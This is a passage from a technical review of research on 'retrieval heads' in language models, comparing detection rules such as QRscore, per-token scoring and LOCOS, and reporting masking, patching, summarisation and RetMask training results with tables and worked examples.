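| Single-hop, realistic facts, varied text | 60 | 0.37 | **0.59** | 0.52 | 0.26 |
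| Single-hop, realistic facts, filler | 74 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.63 | **0.70** |
| MuSiQue, symbolic | 55 | 0.32 | **0.36** | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| MuSiQue, simplified facts, filler | 61 | 0.34 | 0.33 | **0.41** | 0.33 |
| MuSiQue, realistic facts, varied text | 71 | 0.37 | 0.29 | **0.33** | 0.25 |
| MuSiQue, realistic facts, filler | 71 | 0.41 | **0.41** | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The conclusion fits the symbolic single-hop data very well. Patching the shared heads raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.73, about three quarters of the way to the real-data model, while the other patches made little difference. But in two other single-hop rows, patching the real-only heads worked almost as well, and in the last one, patching random heads worked best.

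On MuSiQue, patching the shared heads mostly failed to help Llama. It raised the score by 0.04 in one row, changed nothing in another and lowered the score in the other two. There was less room to improve because the synthetic-data models started only 0.04 to 0.13 below the real-data model. Even so, the symbolic-data model recovered less than a third of its gap, compared with three quarters on single-hop questions. This may be because the patched heads are those that copy the final answer, whereas the model can make a mistake on an earlier fact in a three-hop question.

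Mistral's results were almost the reverse. On MuSiQue, patching the shared heads gave the best patched score for all six training sets, though it improved on the unpatched model by at most 0.08. On symbolic single-hop data, where Llama had gained a lot, every patch severely hurt Mistral's performance, and patching the shared heads lowered F1 from 0.15 to 0.02. When Zhao and colleagues trained all parts of Llama, the shared heads lost their advantage. Real-only heads were best in seven settings and shared heads in six, and patching the shared heads in the symbolic MuSiQue model lowered F1 from 0.37 to 0.10. Perhaps full training had made the two models involved in each patch too different for one to use the other's outputs. Whether the shared heads work best depends on the model, the task and the training method.

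### Necessary but not sufficient

Zhao and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads are necessary but not sufficient for good performance on these tasks. The masking results give limited support for necessity. They show that the fine-tuned models rely on their top-scoring heads, but not that a model must acquire many such heads to do well. With all parts trained, a Llama model trained on only some types of real MuSiQue question had 63 scoring heads and an F1 of 0.41, while one trained on realistic facts and filler had 136 and an F1 of 0.42.

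The second half of the claim has stronger support. Some synthetic-data models had head scores very similar to those of the real-data model and still did much worse. On single-hop questions, patching usually improved Llama even though the patched heads were already active in the weaker model, so having these heads can't be enough. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the difference arises earlier in the network, where better training changes the information that reaches the heads. This would fit the shared-bottleneck claim, since the heads would then pass on whatever earlier components had prepared or selected.

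But patching a head's output can't show whether the head itself worked out where to look, because that output also depends on the work of earlier layers. If a head in the better model attends to "Rocinante" when the model answers, its output raises the logit of that name. Copying that output into the weaker model will push it towards the right answer, whether the head or an earlier layer worked out where to look. To tell these apart, one could patch only the head's query, which determines where it attends, and leave the rest of the weaker model unchanged. If that alone restored the answer, the weaker model's problem would lie in choosing what to retrieve, which is a large part of the reasoning on a three-hop question.

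## Other detection rules find other heads

Zhao and colleagues needed a second score to find the heads that attend to the supporting text, because the copying score missed most of them. Other researchers have replaced the copying score. One group scores attention while the model reads the question. Another scores heads separately at each token instead of averaging over hundreds of tests, and a third measures each head's output. The resulting lists overlap only partly, and masking the heads on different lists can affect the same task differently.

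### Attention from the question to the evidence

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that copying a planted sentence is a poor guide to how models find information in realistic documents. Their QRscore ignores the answer and measures how much attention a head sends from the question to the passages that contain the evidence:

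$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d \in D^*}\ \sum_{t_q \in q}\ \sum_{t_d \in d} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

Here $|q|$ is the number of tokens in the question, $D^*$ is the set of relevant passages, and $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is the attention weight from a question token to a passage token in head $h$. Suppose a question has four tokens, and in one head they place 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 of their attention on the relevant passage. These sum to 1.2, and dividing by the four tokens gives a score of 0.3. The score doesn't depend on which words of the passage the head attends to, or on whether the model later repeats any of them.

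QRHeads are the heads with the highest average score over a set of questions. To find them, Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories from LongMemEval, a test of memory in chat assistants. The method needs labels for the relevant passages but no answers.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8 of the top 32 QRHeads are also among the top 32 needle-scored heads, while two random lists of that length would share one on average. The top 64 of each share 32 heads, against 4 by chance, so the two rankings differ most at the very top.

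Masking the top 32 QRHeads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the top 32 needle-scored heads did much less harm. This is surprising because the needle-scored heads were selected on the needle test itself. Part of the reason may be that 32 heads were too few, since Ma and Okazaki counted 40 needle-scored heads in Llama-3.1-8B and some of them probably kept working. QRHeads may also locate the passage first, with the copying heads depending on them, but nobody has tested this. Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their heads work so well. The difference was less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where masking 16 QRHeads did more damage than masking 16 needle-scored heads, but the gap narrowed with 32 masked.

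Chance differences in the choice of questions can't explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues repeated the detection with three separate sets of 128 questions, and any two of the resulting top-64 lists shared 50 to 57 heads.

They also checked whether the improvement came from the new formula or from the more realistic questions. They used the attention of 16 heads to rank passages in LongMemEval and measured how many of the relevant passages ranked highest.

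| Rule | Detection data | Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | Recall, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | none | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| Copying score | Needle test | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| QRscore | Needle test | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| QRscore | Natural Questions (search queries) | 83.9 | 80.2 |
| QRscore | LongMemEval | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The formula alone accounts for 1.9 of the 4.1 points gained in Llama and 9.0 of the 12.5 in Qwen. But this test favours QRscore because it ranks passages by the same kind of attention that the score rewards. It shows which heads attend to the evidence, but masking is needed to find out which of them the model relies on.

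A further experiment separates finding evidence from reasoning with it. The model reads a whole book, its QRHeads pick out the most relevant chapters, and the model then judges a claim about the book from those chapters alone. The claims come from the CLIPPER dataset, and judging each one requires several pieces of evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method improved accuracy by more than 10% compared with using the whole book. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the top five chapters included 94.6% of the relevant ones, close to the 98.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Yet the small model's accuracy was 24.4%, no better than with the whole book (25.2%), while the large model reached 74.1%. The small model did poorly even with nearly all the relevant chapters, so good retrieval heads are not enough for this task.

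### Retrieval heads token by token

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* keeps the original copying condition but doesn't average over tokens. A head counts as a retrieval head only at the steps where it meets that condition. The needle is a long random identifier.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met this condition per token, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. Only about 6 of the 13 heads carried over from one token to the next, based on a Jaccard similarity (shared heads divided by distinct heads in both sets) of 0.28.

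The researchers also compared the active heads with fixed lists of the heads with the highest average scores. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Active heads per token | Active at least once | Jaccard with fixed top 20 | Jaccard with fixed top 100 | Share of active heads in the top 100, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 95% |
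| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 99% |

Their own numbers contradict their conclusion, drawn from the low similarities, that even a longer fixed list leaves out most of the active heads. With 13 active heads and a list of the top 100, the Jaccard similarity can't exceed 13 divided by 100, or 0.13, even if the list includes all 13. The measured value for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.124, so at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads must be on the list. The same calculation puts at least 7 of the 13 in the top 20.

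The model is better described as having a pool of up to about a hundred heads, with a different dozen or so copying each token. The rest of the 238 heads meet the condition only occasionally. This agrees with the many low but nonzero scores in the original study.

### Masking the active heads, and compensation

To test whether the active heads matter, the researchers ran each step twice, first to identify the heads that met the condition and then to generate the token again with those heads masked. As controls, they masked the same average number of heads, chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random. Masking the active heads reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the needle test to almost zero and did far more harm than either control.

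This comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed list. The rule selects exactly the heads attending to the right token at that moment, so masking them removes the copying almost by definition. A fixed list of 13 heads will always miss some. Masking a longer fixed list can do just as much damage, as Bayram's test with 87 heads showed. The test is also very strict, since an answer with a single wrong character counts as a complete failure.

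The researchers then masked increasing numbers of active heads and looked for other heads that met the condition only after the masking. When they masked five or more, between 4.5 and 7 heads from the fixed top 20 compensated in this way. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time 20 heads were masked. They conclude that the usual retrieval heads can't replace the ones active at a given moment.

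The figures for compensation are probably too high. For each answer, the researchers recorded the largest number of compensating heads at any one step, because at later steps there were often no retrieval heads left. The rule also compares the attended token with the token that the model writes, and masking can change what the model writes. If a head attends to the wrong part of the identifier and masking causes the model to output that part, the head then counts as a retrieval head although its attention hasn't moved. Some of the apparent compensation may therefore be the model copying the wrong characters, which would also explain why the compensation didn't preserve accuracy.

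If other heads can partly compensate for masked ones, masking a short list of heads will underestimate how much a task depends on retrieval. The counting study found signs of such compensation in Qwen3-8B.

### A looser definition for multi-hop questions

The copying rule is of little use on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine two passages and may not repeat either. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* therefore switches to a score based on shares of attention:

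$$S_t(h) = \frac{\text{attention of head } h \text{ to the supporting facts}}{\text{attention of head } h \text{ to the context, without sinks and nearby tokens}}$$

Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the first token of the input, 0.1 on the last few words, and 0.3 on the rest of the text, including 0.12 on the supporting facts. Its score is 0.12 divided by 0.3, or 0.4. A head counts as active while its score exceeds a set threshold.

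The active heads again changed from token to token, and masking them lowered F1 in Llama-3.1-8B much more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list or at random. This extends the result to a task that needs more than copying, but doesn't show whether the active heads combine the supporting facts or only pass them on. They are, by definition, the heads reading those facts at that moment, so losing them would be harmful in either case.

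The practical advantage of choosing heads token by token seems modest. In another HotpotQA experiment, the model had access only to the parts of the text that five heads selected. Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 0.56 with heads chosen at each step, 0.51 with a fixed set and 0.38 with fixed random heads. With ten heads, the respective scores were 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed set did better than heads chosen at each step, with 0.54 against 0.50. A separate network predicted which heads would be active, and its errors may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

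### What a head writes toward the answer

Both of these methods look only at attention. The method of Gema and colleagues, called Logit-Contribution Scoring or LOCOS, also takes account of what the head does with the words it reads. For each position $j$ in the text, it calculates how much the head adds to the logit of the correct answer token $y$:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \; \big(u_y \cdot W_O v_j\big)$$

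As before, $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value and $W_O$ the output matrix. The vector $u_y$ is the direction in the model's state that raises the logit of $y$.

For the two heads that read from "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki", the formula gives 0.30 × 0 = 0 for the first and 0.08 × 16.25 = 1.3 for the second, so the second head contributes more even though its attention is about a quarter of the first's.

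LOCOS then adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts what an average stretch of other text of the same length contributes. If the needle has $n$ tokens and the whole text has $N$, the result is

$$\Phi^+ - \Phi^- = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

Gema and colleagues illustrate this step with invented but realistic numbers for a similar needle, which mentions the museum Kiasma instead of the Eiffel Tower. In a text of 3,000 tokens, the needle's 12 tokens together add 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 add 58.3. On average, 12 of those other tokens add 58.3 × 12 / 2,988, or about 0.23, so the difference is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The head's final score is the average of these differences over all answer tokens in all tests that the model passed.

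The example also shows that a head can score high even when the needle isn't its main source. The rest of the text adds twelve times as much to "Yuki" in total, but the needle adds about twenty times as much per token, which is why the score is high.

### Results on NoLiMa

Gema and colleagues selected heads on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share little wording with the needle, then disabled those heads on 800 other NoLiMa questions. They measured each answer's word overlap with the correct answer using ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads disabled.

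| How the 50 heads were selected | Qwen3-8B's score with them disabled |
|---|---|
| At random | close to 0.4 |
| Copying score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Copying score on ordinary needles | 0.292 |
| Attention only, needle minus other text, on NoLiMa | 0.148 |
| LOCOS on NoLiMa | 0.000 |

Disabling just five LOCOS heads lowered the score to 0.321, while disabling five needle-scored heads left it at 0.406. With 50 LOCOS heads disabled, the score was close to zero in five of the six models tested and 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

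The attention-only score in the table contrasts the needle with other text, as LOCOS does, but ignores what the head writes. In this model, it accounts for about half of the advantage of LOCOS heads over needle-scored heads. That half comes from dropping the exact-match requirement and comparing the needle with other text, and the rest comes from measuring the head's output.

Measuring the output helped less in other models. LOCOS and the attention-only score did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The attention-only score was clearly better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling the 20 heads it ranked highest lowered the model's score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 from LOCOS. Gema and colleagues tried correcting for the way later layers transform a head's output. The correction closed the gap only when they disabled many heads, and it made the selection of the first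 few worse.

### Controls for circularity and general damage

One objection is that the result is circular. LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, so disabling them will lower that logit whatever the heads normally do. To check this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as also contributing strongly to the correct answer, but mostly from text outside the needle. The models' scores stayed close to normal.

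This only partly answers the objection. By their own mathematical analysis, a head can also get a negative score by reading the needle and lowering the logit of the correct answer, and disabling such a head would, if anything, help. They don't report how many of the 50 heads do this, and the control is informative only if most don't. Tasks that weren't used to select the heads provide better evidence against circularity.

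Three of these tasks don't require information from a long text: naming the country a city belongs to, answering questions about well-known facts, and doing simple sums. Gema and colleagues calculate a dissociation score, which is the relative loss on NoLiMa minus the relative loss on these three tasks. If the NoLiMa score falls from 0.401 to 0 and accuracy on the three tasks doesn't change, the dissociation score is 1 − 0 = 1. In all six models, the maximum dissociation score was higher for LOCOS heads than for needle-scored or random heads, and accuracy on the three tasks stayed close to normal.

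The models kept their stored knowledge and could still do a single addition or subtraction, which is evidence against general damage. But all three tasks have very short prompts, so a model that could no longer handle any long input would pass them too. A better control would put a simple sum after thousands of words of irrelevant text. The sums also have only one step, so they don't test whether the same heads take part in longer calculations.

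Disabling the LOCOS heads also lowered scores on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa, so these heads are not specific to non-literal retrieval either.

### MuSiQue and BABILong

The tests most relevant to reasoning are MuSiQue, which consists of multi-hop questions, and two BABILong tasks that require tracking an object as people carry it from place to place. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Disabling random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05 in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and task.

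Across all six models, disabling LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in only six of the twelve combinations, and lowered it by at least 0.10 in eight.

| Model | MuSiQue | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | LOCOS heads lower accuracy | LOCOS heads lower accuracy; needle-scored heads slightly raise it |
| Gemma-3-12B | Needle-scored heads do more damage | LOCOS heads lower accuracy |
| Gemma-3-27B | Needle-scored heads do more damage | LOCOS heads lower accuracy; needle-scored heads slightly raise it |
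| OLMo-3.1-32B | Needle-scored heads do more damage | LOCOS heads lower accuracy; needle-scored heads slightly raise it |

In Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, disabling needle-scored heads hurt performance on MuSiQue more than disabling LOCOS heads did, but on BABILong only disabling LOCOS heads hurt performance. A researcher who tested only needle-scored heads would conclude that these models need retrieval heads for multi-hop questions but not for tracking objects.

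Gema and colleagues suggest that multi-hop questions need both literal and non-literal retrieval. This fits MuSiQue but doesn't explain BABILong, whose answers are also words from the text. In one of their examples, Daniel picks up a football and goes to the kitchen, and the right answer is "kitchen". The difference may be how hard the answer is to write. Answers in MuSiQue are often unusual names, which a model has to copy exactly. "Kitchen" is a common word that appears many times in the story, so the hard part is choosing the right place. Needle-scored heads may matter mostly for exact copying, and other heads for choosing among candidates. The published results don't test this explanation.

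LOCOS also can't show that its heads choose the answer, because it measures only what a head adds directly to the answer's logit. This favours heads near the end of the network. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36, and earlier layers may have largely determined the answer by then. A head that finds the first of two facts and passes it to a later head would get little or no credit.

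In non-literal retrieval, a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki" may be making an inference or only moving a name already stored there, and its LOCOS score is the same in both cases. If the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, the model reads "Yuki" first, so an earlier head could already have added that name to the state of the later words.

### No single list of retrieval heads

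The next table shows the overlaps between the heads that different rules find. It includes the contrastive heads from *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025), a study of ranking passages, and a patching test that Gema and colleagues used to check LOCOS. In that test, they removed or scrambled the needle, inserted one head's output from a run with the needle intact, and measured how far this moved the model back toward the right answer.

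| Rules | Model | Length of each list | Shared heads | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying score and QRscore | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| Copying score and QRscore | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Copying score and contrastive rule | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| QRscore and contrastive rule | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Copying score and contrastive rule | Mistral 7B | 8 | 2 | 0.1 |
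| QRscore and contrastive rule | Mistral 7B | 8 | 2 | 0.1 |
| LOCOS and patching | Qwen3-8B | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| LOCOS and patching | Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 3 | 0.1 |

Nearly all of these overlaps are well above chance, so the rules find related heads. But masking the top ten heads by one rule will mostly mask different heads than masking the top ten by another.

Even small changes to a rule can change which heads it finds. Bayram used two close variants of the copying score. One is based on where a head's strongest attention falls just before the answer, and the other measures attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. The two resulting lists had about 36% of their heads in common in Qwen2.5-7B (Jaccard similarity 0.22) and about 64% in OLMo-2-7B (0.47).

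These differences probably arise because retrieval takes several steps. Some heads may find the relevant passage while the model processes the question, others may read from that passage during the answer, and others may write the result. Each rule would then tend to detect heads at a different step. Masking any one group could make the model fail a needle test, because copying would need all of them.

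Experiments on images offer some support for combining rules. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, studied four models that have to find the right image among several. They ranked heads by how much attention each gives to the right image, and separately by how well a small trained network can identify that image from the head's output. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads were on both lists, compared with about 9 by chance. Disabling the heads on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Disabling those only on the attention list had a modest effect, and disabling those only on the output list had nearly the same effect as disabling random heads. However, the heads on both lists may simply have higher scores, so a head may not have to meet both conditions to matter.

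The material used for detection can be as important as the formula. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, applied a version of QRscore to models that take text, images, video and sound. They hid a six-digit number in a video, either spoken or shown on screen. Between 69% and 83% of the top 5% of heads were the same in both cases. Scores for the spoken number agreed less with scores for ordinary pictures, so the kind of content being retrieved seems to matter more than whether it arrives as sound or image.

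This choice also affected their results on reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they disabled 14 heads that scored highly for both the spoken and the displayed number. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, fell 22.3 points more than when they disabled random heads from the same layers. For 14 heads selected with ordinary pictures, the difference was only 2.5 points. Although they used the same formula to select both groups, only the first result suggests that visual mathematics depends heavily on retrieval heads.

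When a study reports that a task depends on "the retrieval heads", the result applies only to the heads found with a particular rule and kind of test material. Negative results are especially easy to misread. Gemma-3-27B did slightly better on BABILong without its needle-scored heads, but disabling its LOCOS heads lowered its accuracy, so the first result doesn't show that the task needs no retrieval. Similarly, evidence that one group of heads only delivers input wouldn't show what the other heads do.

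Researchers can reduce the problem by repeating their tests with more than one detection rule, as Bayram did. One of his tests compared the weights of the dimensions that retrieval heads and other heads rely on. His two detectors selected different heads, but with either one, retrieval heads relied on dimensions with larger weights than other heads did in OLMo-2 and smaller weights in Qwen2.5. Few studies that mask retrieval heads during reasoning include a similar check.

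## Summarisation and training against masked models

Most of the tasks so far have short answers, such as a name, a number or a document label. To summarise a text, the model has to choose what matters and write it largely in its own words. Wu and colleagues believe that retrieval heads also help with rewording, and they give two examples in an appendix.

In one example, the model had to paraphrase a sentence about the "Whispering Forest of Lunthera", which has glowing insects and a legend about lost travellers who find their way home. With 100 random heads masked, the model kept the name and the legend but left out the insects. With 100 retrieval heads masked, it wrote about the "Lunthara Woods", where "murmurous shapes say colossal tales", and the travellers disappeared.

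Wu and colleagues give no scores for these examples and don't say how many sentences they tried. The paraphrases also involve a lot of copying. In the other example, about Virelia's Crescent Lake, the model with random heads masked repeated the last nine words unchanged. The examples show that masking retrieval heads can make a model lose invented names and details, but they provide little evidence about condensing a text.

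### Masking heads while a model summarises news

Gema and colleagues tested summary writing directly in *DeCoRe*. They masked needle-scored heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct while it summarised 1,000 BBC articles from a dataset called XSum, and they scored the summaries in three ways:

- ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary.
- BERTScore measures how close the summary is in meaning to the reference, using another model's word vectors.
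- factKB is a trained model that rates whether the summary is factually consistent with the article.

The values for random heads are averages over several draws, and the last column includes their spread.

| Heads masked | ROUGE-L, retrieval | ROUGE-L, random | BERTScore, retrieval | BERTScore, random | factKB, retrieval | factKB, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 19.9 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
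| 10 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 36.6 | 44.5 ± 4.9 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 26.0 | 32.3 ± 14.7 |
| 100 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 17.1 | 28.5 ± 9.3 |

Masking 100 retrieval heads cut the factual consistency of summaries by almost two thirds. It hardly changed the ROUGE-L score, and masking random heads lowered that score more, so retrieval heads would seem irrelevant to summarisation if ROUGE-L were the only measure.

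If a model without its retrieval heads gets a few names and figures wrong, its word-overlap scores will barely fall. Suppose the reference is "Leeds council approves £40m tram line". The summary "Leeds council approves £14m tram line" gets the figure wrong but has five of the six words in the right order, so its ROUGE-L is 0.83. "A new £40m tram route will be built in Leeds" is accurate but shares only "£40m tram" in order, so it scores 0.25.

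Masking ten retrieval heads gave the clearest result. Factual consistency fell by 11 points, compared with 3 for random heads, while the other two scores stayed the same, so the summaries probably hadn't become worse in general. With 50 heads masked, the gap between retrieval and random heads is well within the spread of the random draws. With 100 masked, the falling BERTScore suggests that the writing itself had deteriorated, and masking random heads lowered factKB by almost two thirds as much as masking retrieval heads.

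*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) found that removing any single attention head from a summarisation model made no significant difference to ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. The researchers concluded that individual heads can be shut down without affecting performance. That may be true, but word overlap is an insensitive measure, and a measure of factual accuracy could have given a different answer.

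### Using the masked model as a bad example

Gema and colleagues then used the masked model to improve the intact one. At each step both models predict the next token, and their method favours tokens that the intact model considers much more likely than the masked model does:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{p_{\text{intact}}(x)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{masked}}(x)^{\alpha}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and, in the main version, increases with the intact model's uncertainty. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the intact model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.5 and "London" 0.4, while the masked model gives them 0.1 and 0.4. The formula gives 0.5² / 0.1 = 2.5 for "Leeds" and 0.4² / 0.4 = 0.4 for "London", so "Leeds" goes from 1.25 times as likely as "London" to about six times as likely.

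Steering away from a model with 90 retrieval heads masked raised the factKB score on XSum from 47.6 to 66.1. With 90 random heads masked instead, the score still reached 59.0 on average. More than half of the improvement therefore came from steering away from any damaged model, and choosing retrieval heads added about 7 points. An existing method that steers away from the same model run without the article reached 67.2. Masking retrieval heads thus worked about as well as hiding the article, as expected if the model uses these heads to retrieve the article's contents.

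### Longer documents

XSum consists of short news stories, and no published experiment appears to have masked needle-scored heads while a model summarised a long document. The closest evidence comes from research on shrinking the KV cache, where the heads stay active but can attend to only part of the text.

Fu and colleagues tested a version of HeadKV that gives extra cache space to heads with high needle scores on three summarisation datasets, GovReport (government reports), QMSum (meeting transcripts) and MultiNews (groups of news articles). *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025) lists their average lengths as about 8,700, 10,600 and 2,100 words. The usual measure is ROUGE-L. The table compares this version with SnapKV, which gives every head the same space, with both keeping an average of 128 tokens per head. The summarisation rows average the three datasets,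 and the question-answering rows average six others.

| Model and task | Full cache | Equal space | More space for needle-scored heads | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, question answering | 32.9 | 26.4 | 30.4 | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B, summarisation | 26.2 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 19% |
| Mistral-7B, question answering | 33.0 | 26.7 | 31.0 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B, summarisation | 28.1 | 21.6 | 22.5 | 14% |

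Extra cache space for needle-scored heads helped much less with summaries than with questions. One explanation is that summarising depends on a wider range of heads. Another is that a question usually concerns a few sentences, which fit into a small cache, whereas a summary has to cover the whole document. The metric may also miss part of the benefit. Fu and colleagues didn't test extra space for random heads, so even the one-point gain on summaries may not be specific to retrieval.

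Xiao and colleagues tested DuoAttention on 14 tasks from LongBench, which includes these three datasets. They too compared ways of compressing the cache, so their results don't show what happens to a summary when the selected heads stop working.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SGD-KV*, propose a separate class of "summarization heads". They join several documents together and ask the model how many there are and for a list of keywords for each one. With $c$ documents and a set of keywords $K_m$ for document $m$, a head's score is

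$$I_h = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{m=1}^{c}\frac{1}{|K_m|}\sum_{j \in K_m}\max_n A_h(j,n)$$

where $A_h(j,n)$ is the attention from keyword $j$ in the answer to the $n$-th place where the same word occurs in the document. If a head's highest weights are 0.4 and 0.2 for the two keywords of one document and 0.1 for the only keyword of another, the document averages are 0.3 and 0.1, and the head scores 0.2.

This is still largely a copying score. A head gets credit only for words that occur in both the text and the answer, not for helping to condense three sentences into a new phrase, so it is unsurprising that the top 20% of heads overlap considerably with those that score highest for retrieval. Liu and colleagues found clearer differences among lower-ranked heads. They tested their method on long conversations, BABILong and a benchmark that requires information from most of the input, but not on written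 summaries. The name "summarization heads" therefore describes the material used to detect the heads more than any function they have been shown to perform.

### Training a model against its masked version

Ma and Okazaki also use a masked model as a bad example, but during training rather than while the model is answering. Their method, RetMask, works as follows:

1. Take a user's instruction from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.
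2. Have the model answer it twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked.
3. Train the model, with all its heads working, to prefer the first answer to the second.

They repeated this for about 294,000 instructions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking 40 heads. The instructions averaged only 64 tokens and the answers 495, although they aimed to improve performance on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

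The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a given instruction, let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability of an answer $y$ under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the original model. The logarithm of their ratio, $r(y) = \log\,(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, is positive if training has made the answer more likely. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training minimises

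$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start the two models are identical, so $r$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training $r$ is 2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The difference is 5, which $\beta = 0.1$ reduces to 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

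Almost any sensible set of preferences might improve a model somewhat. To find out whether retrieval heads matter in particular, Ma and Okazaki trained other versions with rejected answers from different sources:

- the same model with 40 randomly chosen non-retrieval heads masked
- the same model with 40 heads masked at random, which could include retrieval heads
- a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct
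- the intact model itself, with another language model picking out the worse answers

### Citation and re-ranking against summarisation

The table shows the results on HELMET with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

| Task | Before training | RetMask | Non-retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked | Smaller model | Worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up planted facts | 95.13 | 95.44 | 96.69 | 96.38 | 94.19 | 93.56 |
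| Questions on retrieved passages | 58.58 | 59.71 | 59.00 | 59.29 | 60.83 | 59.50 |
| Answering with citations | 3.09 | 5.25 | 3.45 | 3.88 | 4.22 | 3.72 |
| Re-ranking passages by relevance | 13.73 | 18.16 | 11.38 | 10.79 | 13.44 | 12.47 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.80 | 84.92 | 84.28 | 83.52 | 83.76 | 83.36 |
| Questions on long documents | 42.69 | 43.84 | 40.93 | 41.32 | 43.15 | 39.26 |
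| Summarisation | 27.81 | 33.45 | 34.62 | 34.10 | 33.12 | 30.48 |
| Average | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.19 | 47.04 | 47.53 | 46.05 |

Re-ranking is the best evidence for a specific effect, because RetMask raised the score by 4.4 points while every other version lowered it. Citation improved in all versions, and most with RetMask, though a score of 5.25 out of 100 is still very poor. Both tasks require the model to keep track of passages and write their labels correctly. Needle-scored heads could plausibly help with this, since Zhao and colleagues found that the heads that copy a document's number are mostly different from those that read the evidence.

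RetMask improved summarisation more than any other task, by 5.6 points, but the gain was larger when the rejected answers came from a model with other heads masked instead of the retrieval heads. Rejected answers from a smaller model produced nearly the same improvement. The training evidently taught the model something useful for summaries, perhaps to avoid rambling or incoherent text, but this didn't depend on masking retrieval heads. The summarisation gain accounts for more than a third of RetMask's improvement in the overall average.

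Ma and Okazaki evaluated only one training run per version, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. A repeat with instructions from another collection, WildChat, supports the main pattern. RetMask scored 6.10 on citation and 19.27 on re-ranking, while the two versions with other heads masked scored at most 4.13 and 12.86. On summarisation, RetMask scored 33.83, between the other two versions' 33.16 and 34.76.

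The summarisation score is a single number assigned by another language model, GPT-4o, so it doesn't show separately whether a summary got its facts right and whether it covered the main points. A summary can get every name right and still miss nine of ten main points. Training against a model that garbles names might improve accuracy without improving coverage, and the score might not show this.

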